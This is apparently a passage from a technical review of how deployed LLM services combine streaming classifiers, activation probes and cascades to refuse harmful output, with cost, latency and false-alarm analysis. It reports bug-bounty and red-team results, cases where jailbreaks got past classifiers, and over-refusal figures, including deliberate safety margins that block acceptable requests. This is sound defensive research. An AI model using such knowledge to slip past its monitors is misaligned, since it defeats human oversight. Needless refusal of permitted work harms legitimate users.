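Qwen3Guard-Stream's rate of timely stops differs by 20 points between the two tests, so we can't tell from SentGuard's 90.5% whether it is better or worse than StreamGuard. Part of SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from the researchers' own test set, which resembles SentGuard's training data. On the other four benchmarks, SentGuard stopped 90.7% in time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 77.8%, and they flagged similar shares of safe answers (8.1% and 8.5%).

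The test with 813 answers is weak in a different way because 91% of them are harmful from the first sentence. A classifier that flagged every answer at its first token would score 100% on timely stops, and only the separate false-alarm test would reveal that it also flags harmless answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful after several paragraphs, where a streaming classifier should be most useful.

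### How much text the user sees before a stop

Even a classifier that recognises harm immediately may stop an answer too late, because it checks the text only at intervals and each check takes time. Suppose text appears at 80 tokens a second, the classifier checks it every 32 tokens, and each check takes 0.15 seconds. In the worst case, the harm begins just after a check starts. The model then writes 32 tokens before the next check starts and another 80 × 0.15 = 12 while that check runs, so the user can see up to 44 harmful tokens, or about 150 characters. In the best case, the harm begins with the last token before a check, and the user sees 13 harmful tokens.

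The service can reduce this by showing the text with a delay:

| Tokens held back | Delay | Harmful tokens visible, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 44 |
| 12 | 0.15 seconds | 32 |
| 32 | 0.4 seconds | 12 |
| 44 | 0.55 seconds | 0 |

If the classifier needs another 50 tokens to detect the harm, the worst case rises to 94 tokens, and the user still sees 50 of them even with 44 held back.

More frequent checks also help, up to a point. With a check every 8 tokens, the worst case without a delay would be 20 tokens. But 8 tokens take only 0.1 seconds to write, so the software would have to start a new check before the previous one had finished. Classifiers that check every token avoid this because they are much faster. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per check for StreamGuard and similar classifiers. At 80 tokens a second, a new token appears every 12.5 milliseconds,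 so each check usually finishes before the next token appears.

SentGuard checks each sentence before releasing it, while the model writes the next one. Yu and colleagues simulated this for an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model during every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model writes added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each check finished before the next chunk did. The user also has to wait for the model to finish the first chunk. Once released, a sentence stays visible even if a later one makes it dangerous.

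For simple rules, holding text back can give a guarantee. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a mechanism that releases text piece by piece and is equivalent to checking it in a buffer. The guarantee covers only a narrow policy the operator specifies in advance, and the mechanism can't detect a paraphrase.

A service that holds text back can also have the model replace a flagged passage instead of stopping the answer. The Qwen Team combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, which goes back to before the flagged text and has the model try again, up to five times. With a 40-token buffer, the share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7% on a test made up mostly of jailbreaks. The user waited for an extra 70 tokens on average, or about 0.9 seconds at 80 tokens a second.

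### Why long answers get more false alarms

A classifier that is accurate on individual tokens can still be unusable on long answers, because every check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check of a safe answer has an independent probability *f* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in *N* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* = 0.1% and a check at every token, the chance of wrongly stopping a safe answer is about 10% for 100 tokens, 39% for 500, and 63% for 1,000.

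Requiring two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, reduces false stops, but the size of the reduction depends on whether errors are independent. If they are, the chance of a false stop in 500 tokens falls from 39% to about 0.05%. But errors tend to come in groups, because the classifier may flag several tokens in a row in a harmless passage about overdoses. If a false flag has an even chance of continuing to the next token, the chance of a false stop falls only to about 22%. The rule also delays each correct stop by at least one token and misses harm that the classifier flags at only one token.

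Smoothing uses more of the earlier scores. One common method updates a running average *m* with each new score *s*:

*mₜ* = *αsₜ* + (1 − *α*)*mₜ*₋₁.

With *α* = 0.25 and an average that starts at 0, a single false score of 1 raises the average to 0.25, below a threshold of 0.5. If the score stays at 1, the average rises to 0.44 and then 0.58, so the software stops the answer at the third token. A smaller *α* filters out longer runs of errors but takes longer to react to real harm. Some versions of *PGuard* apply such averages to the activations themselves, over several lengths of text at once. Some deployed probes also smooth their scores.

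Neither method tells an operator how many safe answers the system will stop, so the operator has to measure that on whole answers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe answer as a false alarm if the classifier flags it at any step. They run the classifier on *n* safe answers and choose the most sensitive threshold at which the number of false alarms, *k*, satisfies

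(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. With 99 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce at most four false alarms. New answers will then stay within the limit on average, provided that they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An operator who sets it with short answers can't expect the limit to hold for long ones.

The researchers compared this single threshold with more complex statistical tests that model the scores separately at each step. On two datasets of harmful conversations, the threshold kept false alarms within the limit and flagged harm earlier than the tests did. It caught more harmful cases on one dataset and fewer on the other.

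The choice of classifier mattered more than the statistical method. A classifier trained on token labels caught nearly all harmful answers, while Llama Guard, which wasn't trained for unfinished text, caught under 80% of harmful conversations in the other dataset. A well-chosen threshold limits false alarms, but it can't make up for a classifier that fails to detect the harm.

### What reasoning adds to a monitor

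Classifiers that write a chain of thought before each verdict are too slow to check every sentence. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured about 10 seconds per verdict for a 3-billion-parameter classifier of this kind. A model writing 80 tokens a second would produce 800 tokens in that time. Na's ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier that doesn't write a chain of thought, gives a verdict in 68 milliseconds.

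ResponseGuard was also slightly better at judging finished answers, with an average F1 of 77.3 compared with 76.6. When Na had the slower classifier write its reasoning again, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases. Its scores were almost all close to 0 or 1, which leaves an operator little room to choose a threshold. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the slower classifier kept only about 10% of its recall.

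Na then ran ResponseGuard after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of their harmful text. But it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which is far too many for ordinary use. Na presents this as a setting for early interception. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms.

FreoStream uses reasoning only after a faster classifier has flagged a token. Wang and colleagues built it on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When the classifier flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about the text and the prediction together, and produces its own verdict. FreoStream stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

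The researchers tested it on answers from GPT-4o, with four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous and four kinds of jailbreak. They also removed the system's two parts, the reasoning and the extra training that improves the fast classifier, one at a time.

| System | Over-refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| FreoStream without reasoning | 28.7% | 12.0% |
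| FreoStream without the extra training | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The reasoning accounts for the whole drop in over-refusal, and the extra training accounts for the whole drop in attack success. This follows from the design, because a second verdict can only cancel a stop. For the same reason, attacks succeed slightly more often with the reasoning than without it.

Na's results suggest that reasoning adds little to a verdict, while FreoStream's suggest that it helps a great deal. They may differ because Na's comparison uses finished answers, which are usually plainly harmful or harmless. A classifier that stops at "overdose" hasn't seen the rest of the sentence, so predicting it can help. But a second check without reasoning might also have cancelled many false alarms, and Wang and colleagues didn't test one. Without any reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream had an over-refusal rate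 of 11.4% in the same test, although it let more attacks through (24.0%).

FreoStream's second check runs while the model keeps writing, so the total time to produce an answer hardly changes. But the check delays the stop after the first flag, because its reasoning can run to 1,024 tokens. If that reasoning takes two seconds and the model writes 80 tokens a second, another 160 tokens of a harmful answer appear, unless the service holds back the text as soon as the fast classifier flags it.

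## How do deployed systems combine several refusal points?

Large providers train their models to refuse and also run classifiers around them. Anthropic has described such a system in unusual detail in papers from January 2025 and January 2026.

### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one classifier to check requests and a second, streaming classifier to check answers as the model generated them. Both learned from examples based on a "constitution", a list of permitted content (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and forbidden content (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for the items on the list, and the researchers varied them by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

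The streaming classifier read only the answer, so an attacker might try to get an answer in a form the classifier couldn't interpret. The researchers therefore also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

For an answer with label *y* (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), the streaming classifier gives a probability of harm *pₜ* after each token. Training minimises

*λ* · *L*_text + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *pₜ*).

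Here BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log *pₜ* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *pₜ*) for a harmless one. *L*_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a normal language model. The formula gives every unfinished answer the label of the finished one, so it also pushes the classifier to label the harmless beginnings of harmful answers as harmful.

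The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a domain. In over 3,000 hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success relied on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

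The prototype refused too much for ordinary use, so the researchers built a cheaper version that covered chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the prototype, not this version. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

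Separate classifiers for the request and the answer missed exchanges that look harmful only when the two are considered together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the request.

The exchange classifier is an input classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 that also processes the response, without special training for that task. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A vulnerability counts as serious if the attack gets useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, where "useful" means at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

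Some of the improvement may come from the classifier's size. The old output classifier was smaller than Haiku, so the new system judged answers with both a larger model and more context. The new system also cost 50% more to run.

### Training a probe to tolerate a harmless beginning

A separate classifier has to process every token again, although the main model has already done so. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the duplicate work with a linear probe on the main model's activations. At each token *t*, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector *hₜ* and compute

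*zₜ* = *w·hₜ* + *b*.

A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores are more suspicious. During training, the probe smooths its scores by averaging those of the last 16 tokens:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16.

In use, a running average takes the place of this window, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens.

The labels are a harder problem because here too they apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same chemistry question and only one later turns to making a weapon, a standard loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability on the shared beginning.

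The researchers instead weight each position by how suspicious the probe already finds it:

*L* = Σₜ *cₜ* · BCE(*y*, *pₜ*), where *cₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/*τ*).

Here *pₜ* is the probability corresponding to *z̄ₜ*, and *τ* controls how strongly the weighting favours the highest scores. The researchers set *τ* to 1. The weights always add up to 1.

For example, if three positions have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table compares the resulting loss with one that weights all positions equally.

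| Exchange | Averaged scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the researchers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns harmful at the end, and the probe notices | −4, −4, 3 | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, but the probe raises a false alarm at the end | −4, −4, 3 | 1.03 | 3.04 |
| Turns harmful at the end, and the probe misses it | −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

In the first row, the probe correctly scores the beginning as harmless and incurs almost no loss, whereas equal weights would have penalised it heavily. In the second row, a false alarm is now penalised about three times as heavily, which suits a streaming classifier because one flag stops the rest of the answer. Giving everything a low score doesn't avoid the loss, because the weights are then equal and the probe still receives the full penalty for missing the harm.

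The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all the layers, and the rate rose as the researchers removed layers.

The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than one about a third that size. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the classifiers did. The test also used recorded attacks, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

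A probe itself needs very little computation, just one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Reading all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, with 5,376 numbers each, takes about 670,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 12,000 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues assume smaller dimensions for the same model and get 377,000 operations, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

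### Why the final score uses both

The production system uses the probe twice. The probe reads every exchange as the model writes, and if its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1. The final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, a probability of 77%. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8, or 31%. The classifier can therefore override a slightly positive probe score, but not always a high one. In FreoStream, by contrast, the slower check could always cancel the stop.

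Combining the two scores helps only if they tend to be wrong about different exchanges. To measure this, the researchers ranked the red-teaming exchanges by each system's score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three systems had learned from the same kind of data.

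Averaging two scores reduces error more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors have equal size *σ* and a correlation *ρ*, the error of the average is *σ*√((1 + *ρ*)/2). Averaging reduces the error by only 3% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 19% when it is 0.3. These correlations are invented, but they illustrate why combining a classifier with a low-compute probe can work better than combining it with another classifier.

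The measured results fit this. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They also did better than the Haiku classifier paired with the smaller classifier, a combination that takes more compute to run. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which makes the results look slightly too good, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

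Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible for many attacks, but Chua and colleagues found jailbreaks of smaller models that weakened the internal harm signal, which would give a probe less to detect.

### What the cascade costs

A cascade saves money because most traffic never reaches the expensive classifier. Anthropic's first cascade, which had no probe, ran a smaller classifier on all exchanges and sent about 10% of them on to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the smaller one costs about 1/3, so the cascade cost about 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of that.

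So the best way to save more compute was to use less on the first check. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

The first check can be much less precise than a classifier that refuses directly, because its false alarms use extra computation but don't produce refusals. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The escalation threshold still matters for safety, because the larger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets pass. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold in the first cascade low enough to catch the vast majority of known red-teaming attacks.

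The cascade accounts for only part of the savings. The version without a probe used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer model and more efficient software had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 the simple calculation predicts.

### How much safer is the newest system?

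The researchers compared four systems. The table gives each system's compute relative to the design with separate classifiers, and the last column gives the share of ordinary production traffic that the system flagged or refused.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
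| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is the most certain result. The vulnerability rates are much less certain because they are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Finding one more in the newest system would have doubled its rate to 0.0101, higher than the rates of the two systems before it.

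The counts can establish little, as a rough calculation shows. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities across the oldest and newest systems, and 22% of the queries to the two went to the newest. If both systems were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the newest. The equivalent chance for the exchange classifier and the oldest system is about 25%.

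The tests weren't equally hard either. For the two cascades, the researchers gave testers sample questions with grading guides, replaced four of the eight target questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. The sample questions and guides should have made attacks easier, so they can't explain the newest system's low rate. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters more for robustness than the model behind it.

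No tester in the bounty programme found an attack on either cascade that got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But expert testers outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks against the cascade that has no probe. A better-equipped attacker may therefore find more than the bounty participants did.

Anthropic gives the new system's refusal rate on harmless queries as 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The paper, however, reports 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, when it ran on real traffic alongside the live system. The 0.38% came from a different system, trained on a different constitution. Compared with the 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the older design, the drop is about a third. The new system flagged more traffic than the two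 systems before it.

All these results cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmless requests rarely resemble questions about making nerve agents, so a classifier for these topics can be strict without wrongly blocking many users. The same design might perform differently on fraud or hacking.

Cunningham and colleagues' paper has two abstracts with different headline figures. The one on the ICLR conference page describes the cascade without a probe, with a 5.4-fold saving and 0.036% refusals. The one in the proceedings describes the final system, with a 40-fold saving and 0.05% refusals.

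### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check looks for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues explain that its 2025 systems used a fast classifier to detect content about biology, and a larger classifier then judged only that content. OpenAI had just begun to treat its products as potentially dangerous in this area. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, says the company treated that launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards.

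A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a small classifier that looks for the topic may miss very little. But it escalates everything on the topic, including a student's biology homework. This is acceptable if biology makes up a few per cent of traffic. A topic filter for cybersecurity would probably save much less computation, because so many people use these models for programming. A probe trained on harm can in principle avoid flagging ordinary work in the same field, although Anthropic's probe did so less well than its separate classifiers.

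Classifiers that reason before each verdict, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, are too slow to run on everything and aren't always the most accurate. OpenAI says in the model's technical report that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. In OpenAI's tests, the open 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat, close to the 81.3 of an internal OpenAI classifier of the same type.

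OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, still combines biology classifiers with the model's own refusals. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused more of them under the same conditions. With all production safeguards on, every version refused throughout, so testing only the full system would not have shown how rarely the early version refused on its own.

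The model's own refusals had largely failed on this benchmark, but the classifiers kept the system safe on these requests, so someone testing only the finished product wouldn't have noticed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark even without the classifiers.

According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A new model can be less robust than the previous one, whatever classifiers surround it.

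OpenAI also uses this combination beyond text and biology. It checks the inputs and outputs of its GPT-Live voice models. For Astra's cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, adding further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. Monitoring matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can do damage through a series of actions before it writes a final answer.

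### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on production-ready probes for Gemini reached a similar design from a different starting point. It concerns misuse for cyberattacks, and its main finding is that probes that work on short inputs can fail on long ones.

For example, if a probe averages over all the tokens in an input, 100 suspicious tokens make up 10% of the average in an input of 1,000 tokens. In an input of 100,000, they make up only 0.1%, and the probe may miss them. The researchers designed new kinds of probes for long inputs, and found that they also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

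Anthropic's probe avoids this problem because it averages only the latest scores. But its developers cut the exchanges in their probe experiments to at most 20,000 tokens, so those experiments provide little evidence about longer exchanges.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind found that a probe works best when paired with a language-model classifier. The probe handles the clear cases using little compute, and the classifier handles the uncertain ones. The main difference is that Google DeepMind prompted an existing language model, while Anthropic fine-tuned one for the task. According to the paper, its findings informed the misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. Neither lab has tested its probes on the other's attacks, so we can't tell from their error rates which design is better.

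### Adjusting the system to the user

For its newest models, Anthropic also considers who is asking, which no classifier can determine from the text. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need, such as biomedical researchers, can apply for access to Mythos.

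The reason for this split is clearest in cybersecurity. In its account of the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
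| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from false positives |

An authorised security tester and a criminal may make exactly the same request, so a better classifier can't tell them apart, though a verification programme sometimes can.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers acceptable, and calls these a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The over-refusal rate is probably much higher for security requests than the 0.05% for chemical and nuclear topics, because ordinary security work so closely resembles the forbidden kind.

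Such a margin can narrow after launch. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 while still refining the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the original blocks had been unnecessary.

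Anthropic's description of Fable 5's classifiers doesn't specify whether they use the cascade with a probe. That cascade guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the paper, which is still the clearest published description of how the company combines its refusal points.

Other checks run after the answer. An Anthropic safeguards plan pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. The offline classifiers can be slow because no user is waiting for them. They can't block an answer the user already has, but the plan assumes that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Detecting the first few could leave time to withhold the rest.

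## What does each refusal point cost in delay, computation and lost answers?

Users usually wait while the system decides whether to refuse, unless the check runs offline. Harmless users bear most of the delay because they send nearly all the requests.

### A delay model with one set of speeds

Suppose, using invented figures, that the main model takes *T* = 0.5 seconds to read a request and write its first token, and then writes *v* = 80 tokens a second. Its answers are 400 tokens long, so without any checks an answer begins after 0.5 seconds and ends after 5.5 seconds. A separate classifier needs *c* = 0.15 seconds for each check. A reasoning model writes 800 tokens before its answer. Any answer that turns harmful does so after 150 tokens.

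If the classifier runs before the model, the user waits *c* + *T* for the first word. If it runs beside the model and the service holds the answer until the verdict arrives, the wait is the longer of *c* and *T*. A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so the wait stays at *T*. If the model first writes *R* tokens of reasoning, the wait is *T* + *R*/*v*. If the service checks and releases the answer in blocks of *B* tokens, the wait is *T* + *B*/*v* + *c*.

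Any-Depth Alignment, which makes the model reassess its unfinished answer, doesn't delay the first word. But each check in its generative version can pause the answer while the model writes up to 20 trial tokens, which takes 0.25 seconds here. With a check every 100 tokens, the trials can add 20% to the tokens generated and a second to the response time.

| Refusal point | Harmless answer begins | Harmless answer ends | Refusal arrives | Extra computation | What the user has seen by then |
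|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier before the model | 0.65 s | 5.65 s | 0.15 s | Classifier reads every request | Nothing |
| Classifier beside the model | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | 0.15 s | The same, plus 0.15 s of main-model work per refusal | Nothing |
| Probe at the end of the request | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | 0.5 s | Almost none | Nothing |
| Refusal after reasoning | 10.5 s | 15.5 s | 10.5 s | 800 reasoning tokens per refusal | Nothing, if the reasoning is hidden |
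| Any-Depth Alignment, every 100 tokens | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 3.5 s | Up to 20% more tokens | 200 tokens, 50 of them harmful |
| Buffered release, 100-token blocks | 1.9 s | 5.65 s | 3.15 s | Classifier reads every answer | 100 tokens, none harmful |

Running the classifier before the model instead of beside it adds 0.15 seconds per request, the difference between the first two rows. Over a million requests, that is about 42 hours of waiting. Running it beside the model wastes main-model work only on requests that the classifier refuses. If it refuses 0.05% of them, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest published system flagged, it wastes 75 seconds of work over the same million requests.

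When an agent is stopped late, it has wasted a little money on tokens, but it may also have done something it can't undo, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, explains that input checks run at the same time as the model by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a check fails. OpenAI advises developers to finish the check before starting the agent when an early start would be too costly or risky.

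Running a check in parallel with the model also helps little if the check is slow, since the time saved is the shorter of *c* and *T*. With a classifier that reasons for 10 seconds, like the one Na measured, the user would wait 10 seconds instead of 10.5. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, likewise says that a parallel check in its product delays the answer only if the check takes longer than the model.

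The refusal in the reasoning row adds no delay, because a reasoning model spends those 10 seconds on harmless requests too. The only loss is the 800 tokens the model has written for a request that gets no answer.

The delay and computation added by Any-Depth Alignment depend heavily on how often it checks. Zhang and colleagues checked every 25 tokens in their tests against jailbreaks. At that rate, the generative version can increase the number of tokens generated by 80%, which adds four seconds to the example answer, and the user sees 25 harmful tokens instead of 50. The probe version, at 25 milliseconds per check, would add only 0.4 seconds, so it is a much better choice wherever the operator can read the model's activations.

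The fixed 0.15 seconds per check is too low for some classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that an external classifier took longer as the text grew, reaching nearly 0.5 seconds for a 10,000-token answer. Streaming classifiers that reuse their earlier computation avoid most of this increase.

### Paying for a buffer

Buffered release is the only answer check in the table that prevents the user from seeing any harmful text, but it delays the first word from 0.5 seconds to 1.9. Some cloud providers let developers choose whether to buffer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each piece of text before releasing it, and an asynchronous mode that releases text immediately and blocks the rest if a scan finds a problem.

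Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same choice for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. In the asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. At 3.5 characters per token, that is about 285 tokens, or most of the example answer. Microsoft recommends the buffered mode for uses such as customer chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous mode where the application can remove text after showing it, such as in internal developer tools.

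Smaller blocks shorten the wait. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default interval of 50 characters between checks in Amazon's interface for agents. That is about 14 tokens, so the example answer would begin after roughly 0.8 seconds. But the model writes 14 tokens in 0.18 seconds, so a classifier that needs 0.15 seconds per check would barely keep up.

### What a developer receives from Anthropic

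Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers Claude Fable 5.1 and 5, Opus 5.5 and 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and gives its billing rules as of September 2026. It doesn't list Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, does, and it describes similar rules.

A developer can get three kinds of refusal from Anthropic's interface. A classifier's refusal is labelled and counts as a technically successful response. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the developer's software can detect it only by interpreting the words. Input that fails a validation or copyright check produces an error, as Anthropic explains.

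When a classifier refuses partway through an answer, the response includes the text written so far, whereas a refusal before any output returns an empty response. Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. This keeps a broken answer out of later steps, but it can't take back text the application has already streamed to a user.

The price also depends on when the refusal comes. If it comes partway through an answer, Anthropic always charges for the input and the output already streamed. For refusals before any output, it charges in only three of its five categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Refusals for cybersecurity and general harms are free at that point. Anthropic says it charges for the three categories because they have few false positives and because charging makes large-scale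 attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive.

In June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic didn't charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September, after Anthropic had narrowed its biology classifier, biology was one of the billed categories. A virologist whose dual-use research is blocked may still pay for an empty response, because Anthropic probably doesn't count these deliberate blocks as false positives.

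### How another model takes over

Developers can have a second Claude model, usually a less capable one, answer a request that a classifier has refused. They have to turn this on in the API, but Anthropic's own apps do it by default. In its default mode, the API chooses the second model based on the category of refusal. Some categories, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, have no second model, so those requests stay refused.

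If the refusal comes before any output, the second model starts from the request, and the user also has to wait for the failed attempt. If it comes partway through a streamed answer, the text already shown stays, a marker records the switch, and the second model continues from there. If the answer isn't streamed, the interface drops the partial text and the second model starts again without seeing it.

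Suppose a classifier stops the example answer after 200 tokens and the second model is as fast as the first. The refusal comes after 3 seconds, and the second model needs another 0.5 seconds to start.

| | Streaming | Non-streaming |
|---|---|---|
| First model's 200 tokens | Kept | Dropped |
| Tokens the second model writes | 200 | 400 |
| Answer ends | 6 s | 8.5 s |
| Output tokens billed | 400 | 600 |

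Continuing saves time, but the second model has to carry on from text it didn't write, much as it would after a forced opening. Anthropic normally doesn't let developers write the start of an answer for Opus 4.8, one of the replacement models. According to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic makes an exception for the refused model's partial output.

Switching models can also be expensive in a long conversation, because the new model can't use the old one's stored computation and has to process everything again. In the June prices, writing a conversation into the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the switch would cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the conversation had been on the new model all along. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes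 a refund of this difference, which developers who build their own retry have five minutes to claim.

For about an hour after a switch, the interface sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, if those requests also allow a replacement model. This avoids trying a model that would probably refuse again. But one wrongful refusal can leave a user with a weaker model for unrelated questions later in the conversation.

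The loss in quality is hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. If the overall rate of 22.0% is a simple weighted average, about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The two groups contain different tasks, so the five-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the switch. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% on the whole test, so a diverted user probably gets roughly what Opus would have given them.

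### What a legitimate user can do about a refusal

A model that refuses in its own words can explain the problem and suggest an alternative, but a classifier's refusal includes neither unless someone adds them. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's page on streaming refusals, the response included no refusal message, and the explanation was left to developers. The current interface returns a category and a short explanation, although both can be missing.

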